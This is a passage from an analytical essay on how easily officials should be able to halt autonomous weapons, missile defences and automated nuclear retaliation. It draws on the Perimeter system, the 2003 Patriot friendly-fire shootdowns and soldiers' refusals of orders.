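American nuclear planners have a measure of this kind. According to the Nautilus Institute, Strategic Command defines the reliability of its procedures as the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything necessary to carry it out. But it leaves this probability out when it calculates how likely a warhead is to reach its target, and so assumes that the crews will comply. The instruction containing this definition also treats radio contact between the airborne command post and the missile sites as unacceptable below 96%. A 60% chance of a response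 would fall far short of that standard.

Much of the problem comes from letting each official halt the entire force. If each of the ten officials could halt only a tenth of it, there would be a 99% chance that at least 80% of the force responded.

### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

Two retired American officers, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), wanted to go much further than limiting halts. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, they suggested that the United States might need an artificial intelligence to order nuclear retaliation. The president would choose the responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, pick a fitting one and give the order. They describe no step at which a person could stop it.

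They worried more about time than about hesitant officials. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched missile about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might take only six. Stealthy cruise missiles might destroy the command system before anyone knew of an attack. An enemy who believed that the president couldn't respond in time might risk striking first.

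Lowther and McGiffin also considered other remedies. The United States could put missiles on trucks and trains so that more would survive, attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to strike, or place its own missiles close to its enemies to push them into arms control. They didn't insist on the automated system, and they admitted that artificial intelligence often fails. A program can't learn to handle nuclear war through repeated practice, as it can with the board game Go.

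I think more survivable weapons, which Blair also preferred, are the best answer to their argument. Robert McNamara took this view in the early 1960s. A witness quoted by the National Security Archive (2019) recalled him saying that the United States would never launch on warning while he was defense secretary and Kennedy was president, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles instead. A state could apply the same idea to drones by spreading them over so many sites that enough would survive an attack even if officials took their time deciding how to respond.

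The proposal was controversial from the start. Within a month, O'Brien (2019) argued in *Whither Skynet?* that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue".

### What is known about Perimeter

The phrase "dead hand" comes from a Soviet system called Perimeter. The system used rockets that would fly over the country and send launch orders straight to the missile silos if other communications had failed. Accounts differ on whether a person would still have made the final decision.

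Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described a system that could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, had given a similar account in a December 1992 interview, which Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. He said that sensors would react to light, radioactivity and pressure, that nobody would need to push a button, and that the system was switched off and meant only for a crisis.

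Other accounts describe people in the bunker. The War Zone quotes the journalist David Hoffman as saying that a Soviet leader unsure about a warning could switch the system on and leave the decision to three duty officers deep underground. West Hawaii Today (2012) refers to a handful of duty officers in the bunkers, which the Soviet missile officer Valery Yarynich visited in the early 1980s. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 magazine investigation, mentions only one man.

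*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives the most careful reconstruction of the Soviet command system. The leaders would first send a preliminary command, which made a launch possible but didn't order one. It also authorised a reserve command post to launch if its staff detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff. Outsiders don't know how much freedom the staff had. But Soviet documents show that officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, that too few supported it, and that the system never operated that way.

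In one of these documents, from 1985, the party official Oleg Belyakov complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) reproduces his complaint, which would make little sense if Perimeter had already been automatic. A document from the time is also better evidence than Korobushin's interview, which survives only as a summary based on notes. The duty officers therefore probably still had to decide whether to launch, and if they did nothing, the missiles would stay in their silos.

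Perimeter may also have made Soviet leaders more patient. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who concluded that the Soviets built it partly "to deter themselves". A leader who trusted others to retaliate after his death could wait to see whether a warning was false. Similarly, a state could tolerate a few mistaken halts if it was confident that its drones would survive an attack.

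### When possible objectors strengthen a threat

The political scientist Kenneth Schultz argued in *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (2001) that domestic critics can make a government's threats more believable. An opposition party often gains by exposing a bluff or a foolish war, and it usually knows its own country better than a foreign government does. If it supports the threat, the foreign government has reason to think the threat is serious. In 1898, when Britain and France both claimed Fashoda, a fort on the Nile, leading British Liberals backed the Conservative government's refusal to compromise. France withdrew, although it also had good reason to because its navy was weaker.

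The same reasoning applies to the ten officials. Suppose an enemy thinks a threat is equally likely to be serious or a bluff. Each official has a 5% chance of publicly objecting to a serious threat and a 30% chance of objecting to a bluff. All ten will stay silent for 60% of serious threats but only 3% of bluffs. If the enemy hears no objection, it should be about 95% sure the threat is serious. However, 40% of serious threats will draw an objection and become less believable.

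Schultz's argument works only if the enemy can hear the objections before it decides whether to attack. Officers rarely criticise their government in public, and a halt after the drones have launched comes too late to affect that decision. The argument is therefore a much better case for a public vote by legislators before a threat than for a stop button at headquarters.

Other work on "two-level games", in which a leader bargains with foreigners and domestic groups at the same time, is less helpful to supporters of easy halts. Robert Putnam argued in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) that a leader can drive a harder bargain if a parliament at home would reject concessions. But officials with halt authority block the use of force rather than concessions.

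### A force that can also hold back

A threat to shoot anyone who takes another step works only if standing still is safe, as Schelling also pointed out. If the drones may attack by mistake, the enemy gains less safety by behaving well. Let a be the chance that they attack an enemy who has done nothing. The condition for deterrence then becomes:

(p − a) × H > G

Suppose a force that nobody can halt always answers a real attack but has a 10% chance of attacking by mistake during a crisis. Suppose also that each of ten officials has a 30% chance of stopping a mistaken attack and, as before, a 5% chance of stopping a justified response.

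| Who can halt the force | Response to a real attack | Mistaken attack | Difference (p − a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 10% | 90 points |
| Any two of ten | 91% | 1.5% | 90 points |
| Any one of ten | 60% | 0.3% | 60 points |

With these numbers, requiring two officials deters as well as having no halt, and it makes a mistaken attack almost seven times less likely. The 10% is invented and probably high. If it were 1%, the two-person rule would reduce the difference by about 8 points. A state might still accept that loss, because an accidental war would hurt it too.

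Such accidents can happen without a false warning of nuclear attack. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) suggests that autonomous vehicles from rival states could react to each other in the air or under the sea and escalate a confrontation that no government had intended.

The ability to stop automated forces also makes it safer to prepare for war, as it does with bombers that can be called back. A state could send recallable drones towards a border to show it was serious, without committing itself to war.

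### Experiments on automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether people take a nuclear threat more seriously when a machine would carry it out. Their British respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. At first, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but didn't mention nuclear weapons. Respondents then read versions in which he promised to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored this warning. In one version people would decide whether to launch, while in the other an artificial intelligence would launch automatically.

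The members of the public each read one of the explicit threats, while the members of Parliament read both. The table compares the automated threat with the equally explicit threat under human control.

| Respondents | Perceived chance of a launch | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No clear difference |
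| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points fewer in favour |

Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the 2023 survey, 35% of respondents thought a launch more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Among members of Parliament, the average estimate of the chance of a launch rose from 34% to about 39%.

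Members of Parliament were less willing to defy a machine than a human, even though they thought the machine hardly more likely to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less certain of their estimates for the machine, or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

The 2023 survey stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers dropped that sentence from the later surveys because a real system might include an override. In the 2024 public survey, automation no longer clearly reduced people's willingness to defy the threat, although it still made a launch seem more likely. This fits the idea that a possible halt weakens a threat, but the comparison is rough because the two surveys sampled different people at different times.

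Threats also had drawbacks for the state making them. In the 2023 survey, explicit nuclear threats made the public more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. Automation didn't clearly add to these reactions, but it raised the perceived risk of an accidental launch by 13 points. Members of Parliament saw no clear difference in that risk.

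These experiments compared human control with machine control and did not vary how many officials could call a halt. Among members of Parliament, removing human control entirely barely changed the perceived chance of a launch, so foreign leaders may not pay much attention to exactly how many people can call a halt. The respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was on, whereas a real opponent would often have to guess whether it was.

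A war-game study by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) examined what players do when they have a cyber weapon that can interfere with an enemy's nuclear command system. Schwartz and Horowitz report that many players with the weapon used it, and that in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups that had it launched a nuclear attack. These figures are a reason to worry about what an enemy would do if it thought it could trigger a halt, although they alone don't show that the cyber weapon caused the attacks, because some groups might have attacked without it.

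### Retaliation, defence and attacking first

After a nuclear attack, an official might reasonably decide that killing millions more people would achieve nothing, so the chance of a halt could be well above 5%. The threat can still deter because the punishment is so large. One Soviet document that Podvig cites assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. A 15% chance that the whole force responds would be less reassuring, because there would be an 85% chance of no retaliation. Nuclear deterrence can therefore survive many halts that each stop a small part of the force more easily than one that stops all of it.

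Allies have more reason to worry. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris". Officials who could halt a response would probably be more tempted to do so if the attack had hit another country and retaliation would endanger their own.

A conventional force often deters by threatening to defeat an invasion, which strategists call denial. If the drones respond, the invader loses its army and doesn't get the territory either. With C as the cost of a failed invasion, the threat deters if:

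p × C > (1 − p) × G

When p is 60%, C has to be only about two thirds of G, compared with 1.7 times G when the enemy keeps its gain. But denial depends more on timing than punishment does. A state can still punish an enemy tomorrow, so a 15-minute pause barely weakens that threat. If invaders need only 15 minutes to cross a bridge, the same pause could decide the battle. The case for making halts hard is therefore strongest in the opening hours of an invasion.

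Easy halts weaken threats to attack first more than other threats. If each of ten officials independently had a 30% chance of stopping an unprovoked attack, it would go ahead only about 3% of the time. This would hurt a government that wanted to bully its neighbours. But a state that only wanted to defend itself could benefit, because its neighbours would have less reason to strike first out of fear. The survey experiments tested this kind of aggressive threat, so they are weaker evidence about threats of retaliation or defence.

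### Whether to publish the rules

A secret halt rule can't weaken a threat or reassure anyone. The Soviet Union faced a similar choice about whether to disclose Perimeter. Yarynich thought keeping it secret was stupid, because it could deter only an enemy who knew about it. Belyakov's 1985 note would have included "a notification to the adversary". Thompson said one reason for the secrecy was fear that the Americans would find a way to disable the system. He told KPBS (2009) that the United States, by contrast, informed Moscow about its own backup, which kept aircraft in the sky around the clock.

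President Reagan's administration kept its policy on launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles before the enemy's have landed, partly secret. The National Security Archive describes a directive under which the United States would not rely on this practice in an "irrevocable manner" but would leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about its response. A state with drones could similarly announce that officials can stop any attack it starts and that its response to an invasion is much harder to stop, while keeping the number and names of the officials secret.

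The enemy might not believe the announcement. Podvig notes that the Soviet Union's 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first met with considerable scepticism. Rules inside drone software would be even harder to check, although foreign observers might see officers practising halts in exercises.

A government might also claim that nobody can stop its drones while secretly keeping the ability to halt them. If the enemy believed the claim, the threat would be stronger and the government could still correct its mistakes. But an enemy that feared an unstoppable accidental attack might strike first, and the secret would be harder to keep with each official who had to know it.

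## Whether air and missile defences need harder halts

A mistaken pause usually only delays an attack. If drones stop hunting missile launchers for five minutes, they can often find the launchers again afterwards. But if a battery stops shooting down incoming missiles for that long, the missiles land before it resumes firing. Someone who would let any officer stop an attack might therefore want a defence to be harder to stop.

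Suppose 30 missiles arrive at even intervals over ten minutes, and a battery destroys 90% of those it fires at. The table shows how many would land, on average, if an officer wrongly called a halt.

| What the officer stops | Missiles that land |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| Firing at one of the missiles | 3.9 |
| The whole battery for 30 seconds | 4.4 |
| The whole battery for two minutes | 8.4 |
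| The whole battery for 15 minutes | 30 |

The 15-minute halt that looked like a reasonable compromise for drones would let every missile through. A higher authority would also have no time to confirm anything.

The opposing argument starts from the friendly aircraft and airliners that air defences have shot down by mistake. Each time, somebody failed to stop a missile that should never have been launched. Making halts harder would not prevent such deaths and might cause more of them.

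### Equipment that keeps running in battle

Armed forces already make some machines harder to stop in combat. A "battle short" switch disables the protective shutdowns on military equipment. The name comes from bridging, or shorting, a fuse before a battle so that it can't cut the power. *Battle Short Mode of Operation*, a training text for Navy technicians, describes a switch that keeps a computer running when it overheats. Some of these computers also have a horn to warn the crew.

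Air defence also uses battle short. The US Army manual *TM 9-6115-669-13&P* covers a truck-mounted power plant that supplies a radar and its "engagement control station", the post from which a crew directs its missiles. In certain phases of the radar's operation, signals from the station turn on battle short automatically. The generator then keeps running despite faults in its oil pressure, temperature or voltage, although an overload still shuts it down. Crews may switch the function on by hand only for short periods, because it can damage the generator.

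Battle short is a weaker precedent for harder halts than it first seems. On the 200-kilowatt generator in *TM 9-6115-730-10*, the switch overrides every protective device except the ones for overspeed and short circuits, but an operator can still shut the generator down with the emergency stop. A missile battery built on the same principle would keep running despite an overheating warning during an attack, but an officer could still stop it. Errors also have different consequences, since a generator that runs without oil ruins itself, while a battery that fires when it shouldn't may kill a pilot.

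### Orders to hold fire

American air-defence commanders control their batteries with a small set of standard orders:

| Order | What the crew may do |
|---|---|
| Weapons free | Fire at anything it has not identified as friendly |
| Weapons tight | Fire only at what it has identified as hostile |
| Weapons hold | Fire only in self-defence or on a formal order |
| Cease fire | Fire no more missiles but keep tracking the target; missiles in flight may continue |
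| Hold fire | Stop firing immediately and, if possible, keep missiles in flight from hitting |

Weapons free, weapons tight and weapons hold are standing limits on launching. A commander might order "tight" for aircraft and "free" for ballistic missiles in the same area. Cease fire and hold fire are halts, which a commander can apply to a single target while the battery keeps shooting at others. So air defence already has the kind of narrow halt favoured in the table.

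Under "weapons hold", the strictest of the three limits, a crew is still allowed to fire in self-defence, and it has to judge from its own screens whether it is under attack. If the screens are wrong, the order may not prevent a mistake.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, which the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), by an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, argues that this mode suited Safeguard but not Patriot, which works in lower and more crowded airspace. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic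 mode, but came to rely on it after they had used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery. The computer's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world and were so broad that an ordinary descent could match them. The Tornado's equipment for answering electronic identification queries from the ground had failed without the crew knowing. The battery lacked the codes for another type of query and could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring unit's radio.

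*Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) recounts that the decision fell to a 22-year-old lieutenant just out of training, whose unit had older equipment than it had trained on. She had about a minute and decided to fire. US Central Command concluded that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A brief hold might have saved the plane even if nobody had identified it.

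After this loss, commanders wanted another check before any engagement. They ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The computers kept selecting targets, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer coordinating the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were still in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

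Standby halted the Patriot launchers while it lasted, but the order that ended it also resumed the engagement. The rules for emergency stop buttons forbid combining the two in one action. Clearing every pending engagement when the launchers returned to readiness would have fixed the problem, because firing would then have required a separate order.

Investigators put more of the blame on people. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported an official finding that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at headquarters, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Someone would also have had to abort quickly, while still believing the missile was heading for a real threat.

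The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Every shot now needed its specific approval, and a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for that. In Hawley's view, the decision removed Patriot from combat. It did no harm only because there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down. In less than two weeks, the coalition had gone from trusting the automatic system too much to having almost no working missile defence.

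### How many of the targets were real

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Batteries fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended and destroyed at least eight. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. With some 60 batteries operating, there could have been millions of chances to mistake a friendly plane for a threat, so even a tiny error rate would eventually kill someone. The board thought the largely automatic procedures suited a much heavier missile attack than Iraq's, and it recommended giving operators more control.

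Patriot units fired in 11 engagements and hit friendly aircraft in two of them. An official who knew only this would estimate an 18% chance that any given engagement was wrongful. By the rule p > F / (F + M), that official should stop an engagement only if hitting a friendly plane did more than 4.5 times as much harm as letting a missile land. A fighter carries one or two people, while a missile that hits a barracks can kill dozens. The overall record therefore doesn't support halting engagements routinely.

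The result changes when each type of target is considered separately. Nine of the ten tracks the system classified as ballistic missiles were real. The only reported track it classified as an anti-radiation missile was in fact the Tornado. These are far too few cases for reliable rates, but they suggest making it harder to stop a battery from firing at ballistic missiles than at anything that flies like an aircraft. The possibility that a target is an airliner also raises M enormously.

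The official must also be able to tell when something is wrong. After the shootdowns, the general in charge of Army air defence asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at this. He considers an automated system with a badly trained crew fully automated in practice, whatever authority the crew has on paper. The Army has since taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley found that the Army had not lengthened their training much, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests.

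### An airliner, a cruiser and three F-15s

On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's investigators said the crew had moved its launcher and failed to realign it, so an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator tried to report the target, couldn't reach the command centre, and fired without approval. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, disputed parts of this account and also blamed senior officials.

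If the Iranian account is right, the rules already required the operator to hold fire when communications failed, but he could launch anyway. An easier halt could not have helped either, since nobody else knew what he was about to do. A launcher that needed an electronic release from headquarters might have worked, and so might an order grounding civil flights for the night. The grounding order would have delayed flights by a few hours and left the air defences fully active.

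In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and fired at another after mistaking them for anti-ship missiles from Yemen's Houthi forces. Both people in the downed jet ejected and survived. The Navy later published its findings, which TWZ covered in *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The Houthis were attacking ships in the area, so switching off the cruiser's defences would have been dangerous. But its crew could have held fire on jets returning to their carrier and still shot at everything else.

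Three American F-15Es were reportedly lost over Kuwait in 2026, during the war with Iran. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Hegseth Bans AI Safety, Three F-15E Shot Down by Friendly Fire*, compares the losses with the Patriot shootdowns. That comparison is premature until investigators establish who fired, with what weapon, and how much of the process was automatic. If a pilot shot them down, for instance, the case would offer little evidence about automated batteries.

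### Harder, shorter or narrower

If stopping a battery required two officers, one bribed officer could not leave a city undefended with a single order. The rule would not have saved the Tornado, Flight 752 or either F/A-18, because nobody managed to call even one halt in time. A two-person rule makes most sense for shutting down a whole battery, which does the most harm if it is a mistake and is rarely necessary to save one plane.

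A short hold would have suited the Tornado case, since waiting would probably have cleared up the mistake. But the crew believed that a missile was about to hit its own radar, and it had only about a minute to act. If the missile had been real, a 30-second hold might have used up the last chance to shoot it down. The hold could end as soon as the track's classification changed or the track reached the last point at which an interceptor could stop it. The crew would then have to decide, with more information than before.

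The narrowest halt stops the battery from firing at one track while it fires at the rest. In the opening example, halting fire on one track by mistake lets less than one extra missile through on average. A traitor could get around this limit by protecting one incoming missile after another. If nobody could protect more than two tracks in the same attack without a colleague's agreement, a traitor would raise the number of missiles that land from three to 4.8. That might be tolerable if the warheads were conventional, but not if they were nuclear, in which case even a halt on a single track would need a second person's agreement.

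The loss of Lieutenant White exposed another weakness in protecting tracks. The launcher fired at a ballistic missile that didn't exist, so an order to spare his plane's track might not have stopped the launch. The protection would have to cover the airspace around a friendly aircraft, and every battery in range would have to apply it, since two had misidentified his F/A-18. The Defense Science Board recommended a similar measure, safe corridors for returning aircraft. An enemy that discovered a corridor could send missiles along it, so commanders would have to move it often and make sure every pilot and battery knew where it was.

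On balance, the cases support letting one person order a narrow halt but requiring two people to order a wide one. This is the same graded arrangement as for attacking drones, but with much shorter time limits.

### Five seconds to decide

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks people. Commanders could waive the requirement if a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

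The five-second figure comes from research on how quickly people understand a situation, including a study of drivers taking over from automated cars. ARI reports that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding, and that extra time helps little after about seven. It calls five seconds a bare minimum and says that operators also need training, clear displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

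The proposal fits ARI's main example, Patriot, poorly, because the exemption would probably cover such an urgent defence. ARI says that the Tornado's crew died less than ten seconds after detection, but the British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If the inquiry is right, the lieutenant had twelve times the proposed minimum and still fired. She lacked information more than time. A five-second window might have helped a little in the F/A-18 case, because somebody could have noticed that an order to get ready had started an attack.

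A better version might tie the exemption to the situation instead of the weapon. A battery facing 30 missiles would be exempt, while the same battery facing a single unidentified track would have to use whatever time it had. It would help to follow ARI's other recommendation and give every military AI system a document listing the conditions in which it has been tested and those in which nobody should use it. Such a document for Patriot's automatic mode might have included a warning against using the mode in airspace full of friendly planes, as the Army's original guidance did.

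### Golden Dome

The United States is planning a national missile shield called Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025 under the name "Iron Dome for America". The order calls for interceptors in space that can hit missiles soon after launch, while their engines are still burning. For a long-range missile, this phase lasts roughly three to five minutes, and an interceptor needs much of that time to reach its target. Officials might have less than a minute to approve or stop a shot, and the order doesn't specify who could do either.

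A false halt could be catastrophic, because a missile that survives this phase may release several nuclear warheads along with decoys. But a missed halt could be just as bad. Several rockets launch into orbit in a typical week, and nuclear states regularly test missiles. If the shield destroyed a Russian test missile or a Chinese rocket carrying astronauts, it might start a nuclear war.

The Defense Science Board's ratio of friendly flights to real missiles is even more lopsided here, because in peacetime essentially every rocket that the interceptors could hit would be harmless. The system should therefore need an order from several people before it can fire, and any one of them should be able to withdraw that order. After a confirmed nuclear attack, nearly every new launch from the attacker's territory would be a threat, so the defending state would have good reason to make halts harder.

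### When a shield helps an attack

A missile defence can also help its owner attack, contrary to what these arguments assume. Suppose an enemy has 400 nuclear missiles and a shield can stop 50. If the enemy fires them all, 350 get through and the shield makes little difference. But if the shield's owner strikes first and destroys 90% of the missiles, only 40 remain, and the shield might stop them all. The enemy could reasonably see such a shield as part of a plan to attack.

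Making air and missile defences harder to halt would add to that fear, but letting officials switch them off easily would be a poor remedy. An official who wanted to stop the war would need to stop their own country's attack, because disabling its defences would only expose its people to the enemy's reply. A state that makes its defences hard to stop can best reassure its neighbours by keeping its attacking weapons easy to stop.

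Many weapons can both defend and attack. The US Navy's SM-6 missile can shoot down aircraft and missiles and can also hit ships. Russia has fired S-300 air-defence missiles at targets on the ground in Ukraine. Interceptors in orbit could probably destroy satellites too. If the law made it harder to halt any system that a government called defensive, governments would have a reason to call many more weapons defensive. Erskine and Miller also warn that a system that responded automatically to a cyber attack could in effect start a war.

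The rule would be harder to abuse if it depended on the target. An SM-6 fired at a missile approaching the fleet would get the harder halt, while one fired at a ship would get the ordinary halt. Golden Dome would still be difficult to classify, because the order that created it also calls for ways to defeat missiles before launch, which would mean attacking another country's territory or computers. An official who doubted the warning behind such a strike should be able to stop it as easily as any other attack.

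## What is lost when soldiers can no longer refuse

A government that orders its army to clear a crowd from a square needs thousands of officers, drivers and soldiers to carry out the order. Any of them may refuse openly, claim that the truck has broken down, or aim over people's heads. A leader who expects many of them to do so may never give the order. Drones could clear the square without most of these people, so a state that automates its forces loses a restraint on its leaders. Halt authority works differently from refusal, though it is the obvious replacement.

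### Each refusal removes one share

A soldier who refuses withdraws only his or her own share of the force. Let m be the share of the troops that an operation needs, and s the share who refuse. The operation fails when:

s > 1 − m

If a leader sends 10,000 soldiers to the square and needs 7,000 of them, the operation fails once more than 30% refuse. Below that level, refusals only slow it down.

In an army of human soldiers, no single refusal can disarm the state. An enemy who bribes one soldier puts one rifle out of action, but an enemy who bribes an official with sole authority to halt the drones can stop all of them. The same is true of honest mistakes. If each of 10,000 soldiers has a 1% chance of wrongly refusing a rightful order, the army loses about 100 soldiers and fights on. If one official has the same error rate, the average loss is the same, but it comes as a 1% chance of losing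 the whole force at once.

Some refusals take away more than one person's labor. A general who won't pass on an order also keeps everyone below him from carrying it out, at least until somebody replaces him. Soldiers also watch each other, so refusals can spread through a unit quickly.

Refusal gives little protection when an operation needs few people. A few dozen armed men can kill everyone in a village. If a leader sends 100 soldiers and needs only 20, more than 80 have to refuse before the killing becomes impossible.

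### The duty to disobey

American troops must obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones, under the Uniform Code of Military Justice and the Manual for Courts-Martial. Daily Legal News (2025) describes unlawful orders as those that clearly violate the Constitution, international human rights standards or the Geneva Conventions. It slightly overstates the law when it adds that following orders is no defence, because American military courts accept that defence from a soldier who didn't know an order was unlawful, if a person of ordinary sense wouldn't have known either.

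Lawyers call an order "manifestly unlawful" when its illegality is obvious. On 29 October 1956, Israeli border police had orders to shoot anyone outdoors after a curfew, including villagers still in the fields who hadn't heard about it. At Kafr Qasim the police killed nearly 50 people. An Israeli court convicted several of the policemen, all of whom were free by 1960. In a well-known statement of the test, the judge wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a "black flag" flying above it.

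Officers at several nearby villages had received the same order but let people go home. Their refusals saved people in those villages but not in Kafr Qasim.

The law has the same limit. It forbids a soldier to take part in a crime but doesn't give that soldier the power to stop everyone else. A soldier who refuses an order also bears the risk of being wrong, because American courts presume that an order is lawful unless it plainly directs a crime. The duty to refuse would be little help to the officer watching drones burn fuel trucks, since an order to destroy missile launchers is lawful and the officer isn't firing anything.

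### Security forces and civil resistance

The best-known figures on refusal come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Most of them sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The study also recorded whether security forces defected, counting only large breakdowns in carrying out the government's orders, not ordinary desertions.

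They reported that defections made a nonviolent campaign 46 times more likely to succeed, a ratio of odds rather than probabilities. If campaigns without defections had one success for every four failures, similar campaigns with defections would have almost 12 successes for every failure. Defections had no clear effect on violent campaigns. A review by E-International Relations quotes a more intuitive figure from the 2011 book of the same title: defections raised the probability of success by 60%.

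Both figures may overstate what refusal achieves. Soldiers often abandon a government because it is already losing, and Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged that their data couldn't establish whether the defections or the government's decline came first. Defections also occurred in only about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns.

Other researchers dispute the claim that nonviolence works better than violence. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, found that adding a single failed nonviolent campaign to the main sample in Chenoweth and Stephan's book could, on average, overturn that result. Such failures are easy to miss because they rarely make the news. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, argue that the book misreported some results. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables in April 2026 and, in August, a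 working paper whose title calls the evidence "surprisingly strong". The dispute is mainly about which kind of campaign works better and doesn't show that defections are unimportant, but it is a reason to distrust any precise number from this data.

Soldiers often refuse in quieter ways than deserting or changing sides. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) found that nonviolent campaigns made soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support, while desertion and changing sides were more common in violent conflicts. Senior officers can also resist quietly, as with the "slow rolls" in the title of *Slow Rolls, Shoulder-Taps, and Coups*, a study of military dissent. A soldier who drives slowly or shoots badly can deny having refused, but an official who halts a drone force can't, because the system would presumably record who gave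 the order.

Rulers already try to prevent refusal. Some dictators promote officers for loyalty, split the army into rival factions or create new forces to watch the old ones. According to Kingma Neu (2018), these methods often weaken the military and cause discontent, which can lead to disloyalty when a protest movement appears. A ruler with obedient drones could have a loyal force without these drawbacks.

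### Moscow in August 1991

On 18 August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea, and declared a state of emergency the next day. The group, which included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, sent several hundred tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the Russian parliament building while tens of thousands of people gathered around it.

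A few tank crews under Major Sergei Yevdokimov moved to the building and joined its defenders. They were a tiny part of the force, and their refusal alone could not have stopped an assault. The plan for the night of 20 August relied heavily on Alpha, an elite KGB unit. Alpha's officers saw the crowd, expected a bloodbath and refused to attack. Senior army and air force commanders were also stalling. The assault never took place, and the defence minister ordered the troops out the next day.

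It is hard to say how much of this was refusal. The plotters themselves hesitated, and once Yeltsin had won, commanders who described their defiance had reason to exaggerate it. Alpha had obeyed a similar order seven months earlier, when it helped storm the television tower in Vilnius, where 14 civilians died. Gorbachev then denied having ordered the attack, and some of Alpha's men reportedly felt he had left them to take the blame. They may have refused in Moscow partly because they didn't trust their leaders to protect them from blame this time.

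Even so, the plotters had to take time to ask soldiers to act, and for three days they couldn't be sure who would obey. Armed drones that accepted the defence minister's commands could have attacked on the first night.

### The officer on submarine B-59

Vasily Arkhipov is the most famous example of one person refusing. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships dropped small signalling charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. They didn't know it had a nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, three officers had to agree to fire it, two wanted to, and Arkhipov's refusal prevented a nuclear war.

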